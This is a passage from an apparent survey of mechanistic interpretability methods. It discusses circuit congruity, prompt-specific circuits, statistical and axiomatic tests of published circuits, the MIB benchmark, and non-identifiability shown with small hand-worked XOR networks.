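If the two models have identical sets of implementations, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1/2 and the congruity is 1. If each model's variants are always closer to each other than to the other model's, the congruity is 0. But the formula also gives 1 when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. This could happen if one model's variants form a tight cluster in the middle of the other's widely scattered variants, so reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would be safer.

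The variants are also a narrow sample, because the definition covers every implementation but altering unused components produces only networks that still contain the original circuit. The choice of alterations implicitly sets the level of detail at which the algorithm compares the models.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva relate interpretive distance to d_repr, the same linear measure of closeness, under several assumptions. In each model i, linear maps must predict the output from each layer and each layer from the output, with error at most δᵢ. The two models' outputs may differ by at most Δ. The representations must determine the activations used to measure distance, with error at most ω. A small change to the circuit must change the representations by at most Lip times as much.

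If the second interpretation also has an implementation on the first model's architecture that satisfies the linearity condition, then

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

Similar representations therefore imply similar interpretations only if compression is low. When an interpretation leaves a lot unspecified, κ is large, and the bound allows almost any distance even if d_repr is 0.

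In the other direction, they prove that

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (Lip + 1).

This bound excludes nothing, although it seems to imply that very different representations lead to different interpretations. A lemma in the same paper shows that d_repr is never more than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under these assumptions, so the right-hand side is never positive. This happens because every layer must be nearly a linear function of the output, so two models with nearly the same outputs automatically have similar representations.

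A third theorem, about p₁, subtracts from 1 the probability that two implementations of A₁ differ by more than κ₁ + ε and the probability that implementations of A₁ and A₂ differ by less than d_interp − ε. The reasoning requires κ₁ + ε to be smaller than d_interp − ε, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, a large ε makes both probabilities negligible, and the theorem would give p₁ = 1 even for identical interpretations, for which p₁ is 1/2. Adding the condition limits the theorem to interpretations that are farther apart than the implementations of A₁ are from one another.

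Sun and Toneva describe representation similarity as necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence. Their theorems support a much weaker claim, so the case for congruity depends mainly on experiments.

### Testing congruity

The first experiment used models with known algorithms, which had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count or look for duplicates, and converted them into transformers. They then trained 100 variants of each, with two to six layers and different widths, under a constraint that kept the original algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

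Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This is the strongest evidence for the method because the correct answer was known and the architectures varied within each algorithm.

The second experiment used the task about John, Mary and the drink, with GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit and the Pythia models share a different one. The researchers made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with those heads' outputs on a prompt with the names swapped. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

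This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could explain the result instead. Separating the two explanations would require models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that share an algorithm. Two pairs from different families also had raised congruity, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

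The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for full stops, other sentence endings and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. This pattern is plausible, but there is no independent account of either algorithm to check it against. Even if the result is correct, it would not identify the shared algorithm.

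### Circuits for single prompts

Both approaches assume that a model has one circuit for each task or subtask. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They use a method called ACC++ to explain why each attention head attends where it does.

A head computes the score x_dᵀ Ω x_s for copying from token s to token d, where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for d and one for s. A candidate signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions.

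ACC++ ranks the candidates by how much they contribute to the attention from d to s, compared with competing tokens. It removes the highest-ranked ones until the attention falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. The method starts from components that directly affect the answer and repeats this for each earlier head it reaches. It needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual input. It doesn't trace what caused the output of a multi-layer perceptron, and the threshold is a heuristic.

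For the task about John and Mary, the average circuit in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 with the method's predecessor. Removing the signals affected performance on the task much more than removing random ones, so the signals matter to the model's behaviour as well as its attention.

Franco and colleagues used prompts with 15 different wordings and put the correct name either first or second in the opening pair. They represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with directions, and measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined labelled edges that appear in only one of them. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

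In GPT-2 small, the clusters share many signals, but the signals received by an attention head that copies the answer differ greatly between clusters. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are less certain than the clusters. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fit, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

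The same pattern appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, although the languages shared components. The average distance between circuits correlated with the syntactic distance between languages (r = 0.83), but the four languages (English, Spanish, French and Portuguese) form only six pairs.

### Variation and the task-level circuit

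These results partly answer the question raised by EAP-IG, the automatic method whose circuits changed when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The circuits that ACC++ finds also change with wording, at least in Pythia-160M, and they group by template, which random error in the method would not cause. But the distance measure counts two signals along nearly identical directions as entirely different, so it may exaggerate how much the mechanism changes.

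Whether the variation refutes a task-level circuit depends on how strong the hypothesis is. The shared components support the hypothesis that certain heads matter across the prompts. The results for GPT-2 small contradict the stronger hypothesis that each head also receives the same information on every prompt. Sun's soft circuits could fail to show this difference, because they give each edge one score regardless of which signal it carries.

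Different traces can also come from a single algorithm. Network A uses m₀ on (0, 0, 0) and m₁ on (1, 1, 0), so a method that traces one input at a time would find two circuits, although both are parts of one network that a short rule describes. Similarly, GPT-2 small could have one algorithm in which a variable for the order of the names selects between two branches. The simple algorithm that Sutter and colleagues aligned with Pythia models has this variable.

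Researchers could test this with an interchange intervention, taking the signals that enter the copying head on a prompt where the correct name comes second and inserting them into a prompt where it comes first. If the order of the names is a variable in a shared algorithm, the head should copy the second name, which is the wrong answer. If the two clusters are unrelated mechanisms, there is no reason to expect that particular error.

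Researchers may also have grouped the wrong inputs together. They chose the task because all its prompts have the same kind of correct answer, which is a property of the outputs. Swapping the first two names doesn't change the correct answer, but it evidently changes GPT-2 small's computation. Its circuits suggest a narrower grouping, in which prompts can differ in wording but must have the same name order. For Pythia-160M, the groups would have to be even narrower.

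However, if we redraw the groups to fit the circuits by putting prompts with similar traces together, every group will have a stable circuit by construction, just as every function is invariant under permutations within its level sets. At the extreme, each prompt has its own group, so the circuit within a group never varies. The groups are informative only if they predict something new, such as which cluster a sixteenth wording will join.

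## How published circuits fare in formal tests

Researchers who publish a circuit usually test it with measures they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. Since 2024, several groups have applied common criteria to circuits found by others. Small circuits in small models did fairly well. The circuits in GPT-2 small did far better than random subgraphs but did not meet strict standards.

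### Three statistical tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) started from three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the full model, the rest of the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary edges. They made each property a null hypothesis, to be rejected only if the data made it implausible.

Let M be the model, C the circuit, C̄ the rest of the model, and s a score for performance on an example (x, y).

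- Equivalence: let Δ = s(C(x), y) − s(M(x), y). The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other, |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε, with ε = 0.1. The test statistic is the distance between 1/2 and the share of examples on which the circuit scores higher.
- Independence: the null hypothesis is that s(C̄(x), y) and s(M(x), y) are statistically independent. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects non-linear relationships. Shuffling the model's scores among the examples shows how large the statistic can get by chance.
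- Minimality: let δ(e, C) be the average absolute change in the score when edge e is missing. To find out what an unnecessary edge looks like, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing e has a larger effect than removing one of these reference edges with probability above 0.9, and the test statistic is the share of reference edges for which it does. One rejected edge is enough to fail the circuit, after a correction for testing many edges.

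The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two were in small attention-only models: an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The other two were in GPT-2 small: the indirect object identification circuit, which predicts who receives the drink in the sentence about John and Mary, and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

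| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| John, Mary and the drink | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The circuit for John and Mary outperformed the model on 24% of examples, and the other three did so on 10% or fewer. The test counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails as badly as one that never works. Even a perfect copy would fail if the null hypothesis were read literally, because it never outperforms the model and P(Δ > 0) is therefore 0. For that reason, Shi and colleagues could not run this test on the compiled circuits, and they counted them as passing because they match the model by design.

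The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is only limited evidence of independence. A circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, which can also happen because there are too few data. The induction dataset had 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit's independence statistic was 0.001 to three decimal places, the same as for two of the circuits that failed.

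The docstring result is uncertain for another reason. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix says it is not minimal and that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the reference edges.

Shi and colleagues say in their introduction that removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model. In their detailed results, the share of edges that could be removed with little effect was about 20% for the John and Mary circuit and about 50% for the greater-than circuit. As they removed more edges from the John and Mary circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily. They mention the heads that oppose the correct answer as an example of the complexity behind this pattern.

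### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran two tests that are easier to pass, which compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The discovered circuits are therefore very unlikely to be arbitrary subgraphs, even though most of them failed the strict tests.

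The second comparison measured the damage from removing a circuit. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, it also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the researchers replaced the removed edges' values with those from a counterfactual input, but not when they replaced them with zeros. This is probably because replacing everything is equivalent to an ordinary run on the counterfactual input, while replacing only the circuit mixes two conflicting runs. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

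The minimality test should be the one that stops a whole network from counting as its own circuit, but it can't be run on a whole network. There are no further edges to add, so there is no reference distribution. A definition that relied on this test would need a separate rule for whole networks.

### Axioms for an interpretation

The statistical tests examine a subgraph but not what its parts compute. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) test the account of the computation. They use ideas from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs by replacing exact values with coarser symbols. For example, an analyst who records only the signs of numbers can tell that the product of two negative numbers is positive.

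Palumbo and colleagues divide the network t into consecutive components t₁, …, tₙ, and the proposed algorithm h into the same number of steps h₁, …, hₙ. Let t_≤i be the first i components together and t_>i the rest. For each stage, the researcher supplies an abstraction map αᵢ, which translates activations into symbols, and a concretisation map γᵢ, which translates symbols into activations. The algorithm is an ε-accurate interpretation if four axioms hold for every i, with x drawn from a chosen distribution of inputs:

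1. Prefix equivalence: Pr[αᵢ(t_≤i(x)) = h_≤i(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε. After i steps, the network and the algorithm have reached the same symbol.
2. Component equivalence: Pr[αᵢ(t_≤i(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t_≤i−1(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε. Starting from the network's own previous state, step i of the algorithm gives the right symbol.
3. Prefix replaceability: Pr[t(x) = t_>i(γᵢ(h_≤i(α₀(x))))] ≥ 1 − ε. Replacing the first i components with the algorithm leaves the network's output unchanged.
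4. Component replaceability: Pr[t(x) = t_>i(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t_≤i−1(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε. Replacing component i alone leaves the output unchanged.

The axioms about prefixes are needed because errors accumulate. If each of twenty components in a row is wrong on at most 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

The first axiom detects a false claim that interchange intervention accuracy missed. Network A's three detectors scored 100% when we aligned them with the distance D = |a − b|, although they don't distinguish D = 1 from D = 2. Under the axioms, α₁ has to translate (0, 0, 0) into either 1 or 2. The better choice is 1, which is wrong on the four inputs with D = 2, so the error rate for prefix equivalence is 4/18, or 22%. Replaceability still has an error rate of 0, because γ₁ can turn D = 0 into (1, 0, 0) and both other distances into (0, 0, 0). Palumbo and colleagues make the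 same criticism of causal abstraction and causal scrubbing, which in practice compare outputs and tend to leave out a direct check of internal states.

### Measured error rates

Palumbo and colleagues' main case study is a two-layer transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold, such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false". The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. In their interpretation, the first layer parses the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then evaluate the formula under various assignments of true and false to the variables (32 are possible). The final step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

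The paper tests two descriptions of the neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment in a certain set. In the other, a decision tree can combine the assignments in any way. The error rates in the table are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals. For these two stages, the prefix and component versions of each axiom gave the same rates to the precision shown.

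| Stage | Internal states (axioms 1 and 2) | Outputs after replacement (axioms 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Checking assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Checking assignments, simpler description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simpler description better preserves the model's answers. Because the definition requires every axiom to hold at every stage, ε is each interpretation's highest error rate. The decision trees have the lower ε, at 18.2%. Researchers must decide for themselves whether that is good enough.

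The result in the first row depends on a symmetry. Palumbo and colleagues treated "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as one symbol because they mean the same thing. When they also required the order to match, the error rate rose from 0.004% to 84.9%. They justify ignoring the order because it hardly affects the second layer's behaviour, so their justification relies on a claim about the network as well as on logic.

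The results also depend on the researcher's choice of γ. For the second stage, Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5, but γ₂ set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, replacement changed about 25% of the answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simpler description. An interchange intervention gives the researcher less freedom to choose activation values because it copies them from real runs.

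Palumbo and colleagues' second case study tested an earlier account by Nanda and colleagues of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The account passed with an error rate of at most 0.03%. But its intermediate values are continuous, so the test needed a rule for when two of them count as equal. For one component, Palumbo and colleagues treated states as equal if they had the same later effects in both the network and the algorithm. When they instead rounded that component's values to one decimal place, the error rate for axioms 1 and 2 was 100%. Grouping states by their later effects largely turns a test of internal states back into a test of outputs, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it limits what these axioms can show about the inside of the network.

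Checking the axioms on a sample of inputs takes little compute, but unlike the accuracy proofs for group multiplication, it guarantees nothing about individual inputs outside the sample. Any program with the right outputs also satisfies the axioms if a researcher treats the whole network as one component, and causal scrubbing and causal abstraction have the same weakness. Palumbo and colleagues present the axioms as necessary conditions that may not be sufficient.

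### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits instead of judging one circuit at a time. Its tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small and versions of Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit.

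Every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. To test a circuit, the benchmark runs the model on the original input but gives every component outside the circuit the value it has on the counterfactual. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer the original answer. Let m be the amount by which it prefers that answer to the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is

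f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the empty circuit, so that every component takes its counterfactual value. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Suppose that m is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit. A circuit that leaves out the heads opposing the right answer might reach 6, and its faithfulness would be (6 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 1.5. *MIB* therefore uses two scores. Each method supplies circuits C_k containing a share k of the model's edges, from 0.1% upwards, and

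CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards components that promote the right answer, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, rewards agreement with the model, and 0 is best. The circuit in the example improves CPR but makes CMD worse. CMD is the better score for a claim about how the model produces its behaviour, because a circuit that omits the opposing heads misdescribes the model.

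EAP-IG-inputs, a version of EAP-IG, was the best method overall. It uses gradients, averaged over several steps between the original and the counterfactual input, to estimate the effect of replacing each edge. Its CMD was 0.04 or less for the John and Mary task in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, its CMD was 0.22 with Llama-3.1.

Low CMD does not imply that a method has found the right edges. For the model with the known circuit, *MIB* reports the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71, and a related version scored 0.81. Measuring the effect of every edge exactly, one at a time, scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. The researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, and they note that an edge's effect when removed alone may not predict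 what happens when many edges are missing. We can't run the same check on ordinary models because there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026).

In *MIB*'s second track, a method has to locate a causal variable from a hypothesised algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a list. The benchmark measures interchange intervention accuracy for most tasks. For example, suppose the variable records whether to carry a one in an addition. If we run 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search did best on average, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. No method found the carry convincingly. The best average accuracy was 54% for Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. The models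 may not use such a variable at all, so the low scores could be due to a wrong hypothesis rather than bad methods.

### Results since the first release

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark's hidden test data. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and obtained the highest CPR, including 2.43 on the John and Mary task in GPT-2. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training data, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

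Many differences in CMD were tiny. On the John and Mary task, most leading methods scored between 0.01 and 0.04, which leaves little room for improvement. Good performance on one model also didn't guarantee good performance on another. A method that traces whole paths through the network scored 0.02 on this task in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

In the causal-variable track, a single team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. In a task about cities, average accuracy for identifying the country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, warn that flexible maps may find variables the model doesn't contain. The team's simpler map did about as well as its more flexible one, but neither result removes that concern.

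The benchmark is still in use in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, another attribution method, on five tasks with Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the gradient estimates for curvature. The corrected method did better than EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

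The largest claimed gain is in CPR, where *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports scores 46% to 343% above the runner-up, depending on the model and benchmark. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that most of Matryoshka attribution's lead on *MIB* comes from faithfulness above 1. On that paper's tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR and the worst CMD. The paper promotes a competing method, but the problem is clear from the CPR formula. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score exactly 1, so a much higher score means that the circuits exaggerate the behaviour.

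*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) addresses another gap by separating the inputs that a model gets right from those it gets wrong, which matters most for harder tasks. In the harder science set, Gemma-2 got 237 of the 586 public test questions wrong, and a circuit that explains the model should account for those answers too.

### Testing a claimed symmetry

A circuit defined by its symmetries would still have a subgraph, so CPR, CMD, and Shi and colleagues' tests would work on it unchanged. But the results would be the same whatever symmetries researchers claimed for the circuit, because these measures depend only on which edges it contains.

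Palumbo and colleagues' axioms can also test the symmetries. For a component that should be invariant, we can use the orbits of the inputs as symbols and let γ return the component's activation on one chosen member of each orbit. Axiom 3 then requires the network's output to stay the same when this activation replaces the original. For an equivariant component, the symbol must also record which member of the orbit the input is. The causal-variable track can test symmetries without modification, since a claim that a transformation preserves a variable predicts the result of swapping that variable between an input and its transformed version.

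The benchmarks discussed here do not score a circuit over a whole family of transformations. *MIB* and the shared task use fixed pairs, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reuses *MIB*'s pairs. *MIB*'s causal-variable track comes closest because, for multiple-choice questions, it averages over datasets that move the right answer, change the answer letters, or do both, but the pairs within each dataset are fixed.

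A benchmark that uses fixed pairs of inputs can miss a broken symmetry. Suppose someone claims that Network B's squared distance d is invariant under every relabelling of 0, 1 and 2, and a benchmark pairs each input with the one obtained by exchanging 0 and 2. This exchange never changes d, so the claim passes on all 18 inputs, even though d changes about 30% of the time over all six relabellings.

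*MIB* fixes the pairs with good reason, because the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If we replace Mary's name with a random one, the model has to prefer the right name to a random name instead of to John's. Drawing counterfactuals freely would mix different tasks in one score. A claim of symmetry avoids this problem if it specifies the family of transformations in advance. A benchmark could then sample from that family for every input and report the score under the worst transformation alongside the average.

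## Why several circuits can pass the same test

Two different circuits could share the top score on a benchmark even if its inputs were chosen perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied this problem, called non-identifiability, by training networks on simple Boolean functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation instead of searching for one good candidate.

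They examined two common strategies. Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. Others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that implements it, as distributed alignment search does. Each strategy has two steps, and the study found more than one valid answer at all four:

- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour;
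- a single circuit had several interpretations;
- several algorithms matched the network under interventions;
- a single algorithm matched several subspaces of the network's activations.

### Counting explanations by hand

We can repeat the exercise on a network small enough to check on paper. Network C, invented for this purpose like Networks A and B, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits p and q is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

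h₁ = ReLU(p − q), h₂ = ReLU(q − p), h₃ = ReLU(p + q), h₄ = ReLU(p + q − 1).

It outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is greater than 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

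Of the 16 ways to choose which hidden neurons to keep while setting the others to 0, six give the right answer on all four inputs. The two smallest are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, which share no neurons. The first detects a 1 in one bit when the other is 0, and the second counts the 1s and cancels the result if there are two.

**Interpretations.** Eight logic-gate interpretations of {h₁, h₂} fit the observed values. Each neuron can stand for a statement when it is on or when it is off, which gives four encodings. The two neurons are never on together, so two different gates fit each encoding. For example, if both neurons stand for their statements when on, the last step could be OR or XOR. Forcing both neurons to 1 shows that it is OR and leaves one interpretation per encoding. These four differ only in whether we describe a neuron with a statement, such as "p and not q", or with its negation.

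The hidden layer has a different state for each input, so we can align the whole layer with the number of 1s, with whether the bits differ, or with a copy of both bits. Each choice gives a different algorithm, and all three pass the commuting condition exactly.

Many subspaces can pass the test for the same algorithm. For the algorithm whose only variable is whether the bits differ, swapping the hidden state's component along the direction (1, 1, 1, −2) always has the effect the algorithm predicts. So does swapping its component in any larger subspace that contains this direction. The sum only has to fall on the right side of 1/2, so infinitely many slightly tilted directions also work.

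Some of these differences are harmless, such as the difference between a statement and its negation, or between two directions a tenth of a degree apart. The difference between the two disjoint circuits is more serious because they describe different computations.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses three responses. We could be pragmatic and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help us control it. If we think understanding requires a unique explanation, we could adopt stricter criteria. Or we could require explanations to satisfy several complementary criteria, as in the inner interpretability framework.

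The pragmatic response works as long as the surviving explanations have the same implications for whatever we want to do next, which isn't the case in Network C. If someone accepts {h₁, h₂} as the mechanism and deletes those two neurons to stop the network from computing XOR, the network will still compute XOR with the other two.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, makes a similar reply to pragmatists. Success on a test task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail at the real goal. The goal determines how much has to be ruled out. The paper suggests that a two-way classifier can work with any invertible linear remixing of the features. Steering a model towards a concept requires the right subspace, and editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual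 element. Anyone who demands a unique explanation should therefore say what it is for, because some purposes don't require uniqueness.

### Testing one trained network from outside and inside

Trained networks have the same problem. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on XOR, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the inputs. The network had two hidden layers of two neurons each and used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. They then listed every choice of neurons and, for each choice, every set of connections between them.

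Several choices of neurons gave the right output on all four standard inputs, and many of these circuits did not contain one another. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections did not single one out, because different graphs tied. The researchers therefore represented each choice of neurons by its most complete set of connections and looked for a test to distinguish the leading candidates, numbers 34 and 44.

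The researchers first compared outputs on more inputs. Under noise, both candidates' outputs began to differ from the full network's. Candidate 34's output matched slightly more often, even though its raw score near (0, 0) seemed to follow the full network's less closely. They then multiplied the inputs, turning (0, 1) into (0, 10), for which the right answer is still 1. This did not separate the candidates either.

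When the network was trained almost without noise, the candidates differed more, but which one was better depended on the test. Candidate 44 performed better than candidate 47 under noise and worse on scaled inputs. Some candidates outperformed the full network under noise. Training on only four exact points leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained, so a circuit's success or failure there may tell us little about how the network solves the task.

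Next, the researchers overwrote individual neurons. If a neuron was inside the candidate circuit, they made the same change in the full network and in the candidate and compared the effects. If the neuron was outside the circuit, they checked whether the full network's output stayed the same, as it should if the neuron is irrelevant.

| Neuron overwritten | With a value in its normal range | With an extreme value |
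|---|---|---|
| Inside the candidate | 34 predicts the effect slightly better than 44 | Most candidates pass |
| Outside the candidate | 34 and 44 both pass | All candidates fail |

The extreme values inside the circuit were probably uninformative because tanh is almost flat for large inputs, which hides differences between candidates. Extreme values outside the circuit affected the output whichever candidate was tested. Candidate 34 had the better average over the four conditions, but the margin was small, and a simple average weights the uninformative conditions as heavily as the others.

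### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and independence

For the third comparison, the researchers treated the whole candidate as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. They ran the network on an original input and a counterfactual input, and transferred activations between the two runs. This gives four scores, each the share of trials the network passes.

| Score | Run the network on | Overwrite | The candidate passes if |
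|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The counterfactual input | The circuit, with its original values | The original output returns |
| Necessity | The original input | The circuit, with its counterfactual values | The original output disappears |
| Completeness | The counterfactual input | The environment, with its original values | The original output does not return |
| Independence | The original input | The environment, with its counterfactual values | The original output remains |

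Several candidates scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Only candidate 34 had the highest completeness score, and it also had the highest independence score.

The four scores form two related pairs. Sufficiency and independence both combine a circuit in its original state with an environment in its counterfactual state. If we fixed every activation, they would be the same test. They can differ because the neurons we do not overwrite recompute their values from a mixture of the two runs. Necessity and completeness are related in the same way.

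Network C has only one hidden layer, so there is nothing to recompute and the two scores in each pair are equal. There are eight ordered pairs of inputs with different answers. In the four where the original answer is 1, restoring either small circuit restores the answer, but removing one does not change it because the other still produces a 1. In the four where the original answer is 0, restoring one circuit fails because the other still produces a 1, while changing one circuit is enough to disrupt the answer. Both {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} therefore score 50% on all four measures, so the comparison that separated candidates 34 and 44 cannot separate these two.

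In the trained network, a different tie remained among several variants of candidate 34 that have the same neurons but different connections. Some of these variants do not contain one another, but all had the same four scores. The scores probably match because the test overwrites neurons in the full network, so its result depends on which neurons are in the circuit, not on which connections the researcher drew between them.

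The researchers took this tie as a reason to study weights instead of activations. Goodfire does this by dividing a network's weights into subcomponents and tracing how they interact on particular inputs. But the tie does not rule out better tests based on activations. Path patching can test connections individually because it changes the value that one neuron sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. Using it seems the obvious next step, although circuits would still be tied if they differed only in connections whose removal makes no difference on any tested input.

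### Causes that hide other causes

More than one circuit passes the test in Network C because the network has two mechanisms, either of which is enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Neither rock counts as a cause under a simple counterfactual test, because the bottle would still have broken without it.

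*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, by Aaron Mueller, argues that interpretability methods systematically make this mistake. Deleting one neuron at a time from Network C shows how it happens. Only deleting h₄ changes an answer, because the network then outputs 1 on (1, 1). A search that keeps only the neurons with an effect would therefore return h₄ alone, and with only h₄ the network outputs 0 on every input.

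Preemption is a related problem. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's has no effect, but his would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Similarly, backup heads in language models take over when researchers remove the heads that normally perform a task. An experimenter will find the main heads first and can discover the backups only after removing the main heads.

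Mueller proposes several remedies:

- Test components in both directions, by removing activity where it is present and adding it where it is absent. On (0, 0), setting h₁, h₂ or h₃ to 1 changes Network C's output to 1, so this reveals the three neurons that deletion missed.
- Intervene on sets of components. Every subset of Network C's four neurons is easy to test, but 40 components have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so larger networks need a greedy search, which adds one component at a time.
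- Use more varied inputs. Two components that have the same effect on questions about countries may have different effects elsewhere.
- Build shared toy networks with known redundant causes, and use them to check discovery methods.

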